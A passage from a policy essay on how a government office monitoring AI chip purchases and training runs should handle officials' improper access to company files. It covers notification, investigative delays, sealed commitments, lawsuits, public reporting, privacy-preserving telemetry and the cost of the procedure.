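- In an **improper reading**, an official reads or copies a file with no work reason.
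- In a **disclosure**, the information reaches someone outside government who has no right to it.

The office tells the company about improper readings and disclosures. The amount of harm matters later, in decisions about discipline or compensation. A company may complain that this leaves out accidental readings, and an official caught reading a file on purpose will be tempted to call it an accident. The log helps the office check that claim, because it records how long the file was open and what the official did next.

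The illustration includes a disclosure of the developer's information and improper reading of the records of the other five companies in the spreadsheet. A friend who hears the two numbers over dinner and knows roughly how fast the chips are can work out the size of the run, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The friend then has a good estimate of a competitor's most expensive project a month before it starts.

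A leak may affect other people too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that leaks from compute monitoring could push developers to race, because a company that learns it is behind may hurry and one that fears leaks may try to stay ahead of them. One conversation is unlikely to have much effect, but a regulator with a reputation for leaking could make safety rules harder to negotiate.

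### Telling the company

With 300 companies and perhaps ten serious incidents a year, the office need not worry about sending too many notices. A more serious objection is that a notice can reveal an investigation. In the illustration, prosecutors ask for a 30-day delay because they worry that news of the leak will reach the friend, who might delete messages. The commissioner allows one week, because prosecutors can secure the messages by then and the training run starts on 5 April.

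The six companies receive their notices on 24 March. Each notice describes the record, the date of the look-up, what the official read and who received the information. The developer also learns that the information reached a rival, so the developer has 12 days to change its plans or protect its launch. It does not need the official's name to do this, and disciplinary proceedings may still be under way.

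Delays can be much longer if the company itself is a suspect. Suppose an official improperly reads the file of a developer that the office is secretly investigating for smuggling. Notifying the developer might prompt it to ask who else had looked at its file. The commissioner should be able to renew a delay, but only for a fixed period and with written reasons, because secrecy without an end date tends to become permanent. Frankle and colleagues cite a federal judge, Stephen Smith, who found that courts often forget to unseal surveillance orders after the reason for secrecy has gone.

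The office could write the notice on time, publish a commitment to it, and open the commitment when the delay ends, so the company can verify that nobody rewrote the notice in the meantime. But if the office published commitments only when it was withholding a notice, each commitment would be a warning. Frankle and colleagues make this point about courts in low-crime areas, where the existence of an order could alert a criminal group. With 300 companies, the office could publish one commitment for each company every month and keep them all sealed for a year. Nearly all would contain a statement that the office had withheld nothing.

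A more generous rule would show companies every look-up, proper or not. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends that, where possible, data from chips be shared only with the owner's knowledge and consent. That suits routine reporting but not a smuggling inquiry. The office could instead give each company its full access log after a year, leaving out entries that the commissioner agrees to protect. A compliance manager could read 200 entries in a morning and would know better than any auditor which ones were unrelated to the company's own applications.

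Companies should also be able to sue, as taxpayers can. Fear of lawsuits might make the office reluctant to report, so a court should award less if the office gave notice on time and more if it hid the incident. The law should not treat the first notice as an admission of liability, or lawyers will spend the first two days removing its useful details. Misuse of a file also should not automatically end an unrelated case against the company. If inspectors can prove smuggling with other evidence, the case should continue even if an official in another team looked at the company's file out of curiosity.

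### Publishing totals

A yearly report should give the number of look-ups, incidents of each grade, and companies the office told. It should also separate the incidents that staff reported from those that auditors, cloud providers or the companies found, because self-reporting is not working if auditors and outsiders find nearly everything. The report should also give the median time from suspicion to first notice.

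Detailed figures can identify a company. If a quarterly report showed one disclosure about a planned training run in the Gulf, readers would try to guess which company it was, and the share price of a publicly traded developer might move. A yearly total without locations avoids most of these problems, and the commissioner can give a legislative committee the details in private. The report should also list any tools whose use the office did not record, a warning that readers of the FBI's query totals needed but did not get.

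### Collecting less information

Researchers have proposed ways to check computing use while revealing fewer secrets to officials. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents software that recognises AI training from hardware readings such as power use and is meant to protect the privacy of law-abiding companies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes special hardware that could prove that a training run met a set of technical requirements without revealing the exact figures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving auditors of the largest data centres detailed but anonymous usage reports.

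In the illustration, removing names would have done little to limit the damage, because the location and number of chips identify the developer. A proof that the run stayed below a legal limit would have helped more, because the official would not have seen the run's size. But a licensing officer still has to know who is buying the chips and where they are going, so licence files will remain sensitive however usage reports change.

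### Cost and caution

If two auditors, two software engineers and an investigator cost $250,000 each a year, the procedure would cost $1.25 million a year. That is about 0.3 percent of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Old technology could be a bigger obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's systems as outdated, and ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to introduce near-real-time monitoring of its searches within a year. Adding a log to an old database is expensive, so a department should require logging when it buys a new system.

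Officials might also avoid useful look-ups for fear of the auditors, and so miss a smuggler. FBI managers had the same worry about Section 702. But sensitive queries, which face some of the strictest approval rules, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff. (The Inspector General's higher figure for an overlapping year seems to have been counted differently.) The FBI attributed the increase to operational need and growing familiarity with the rules. Some analysts may still have held back, but strict approval evidently did not stop analysts who had a reason to search.

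Practice would probably help nervous staff. Almost every witness in the Inspector General's review thought FBI employees would benefit from a training system where mistakes had no consequences, but the FBI's main search system was too old to include one. The compute office could build a practice copy of its database, filled with invented companies. It could also measure excessive caution more easily than the FBI can, because each licence application has a known list of records that an official should consult. Every month, the auditors could count the licences officials approved without opening the buyer's file.
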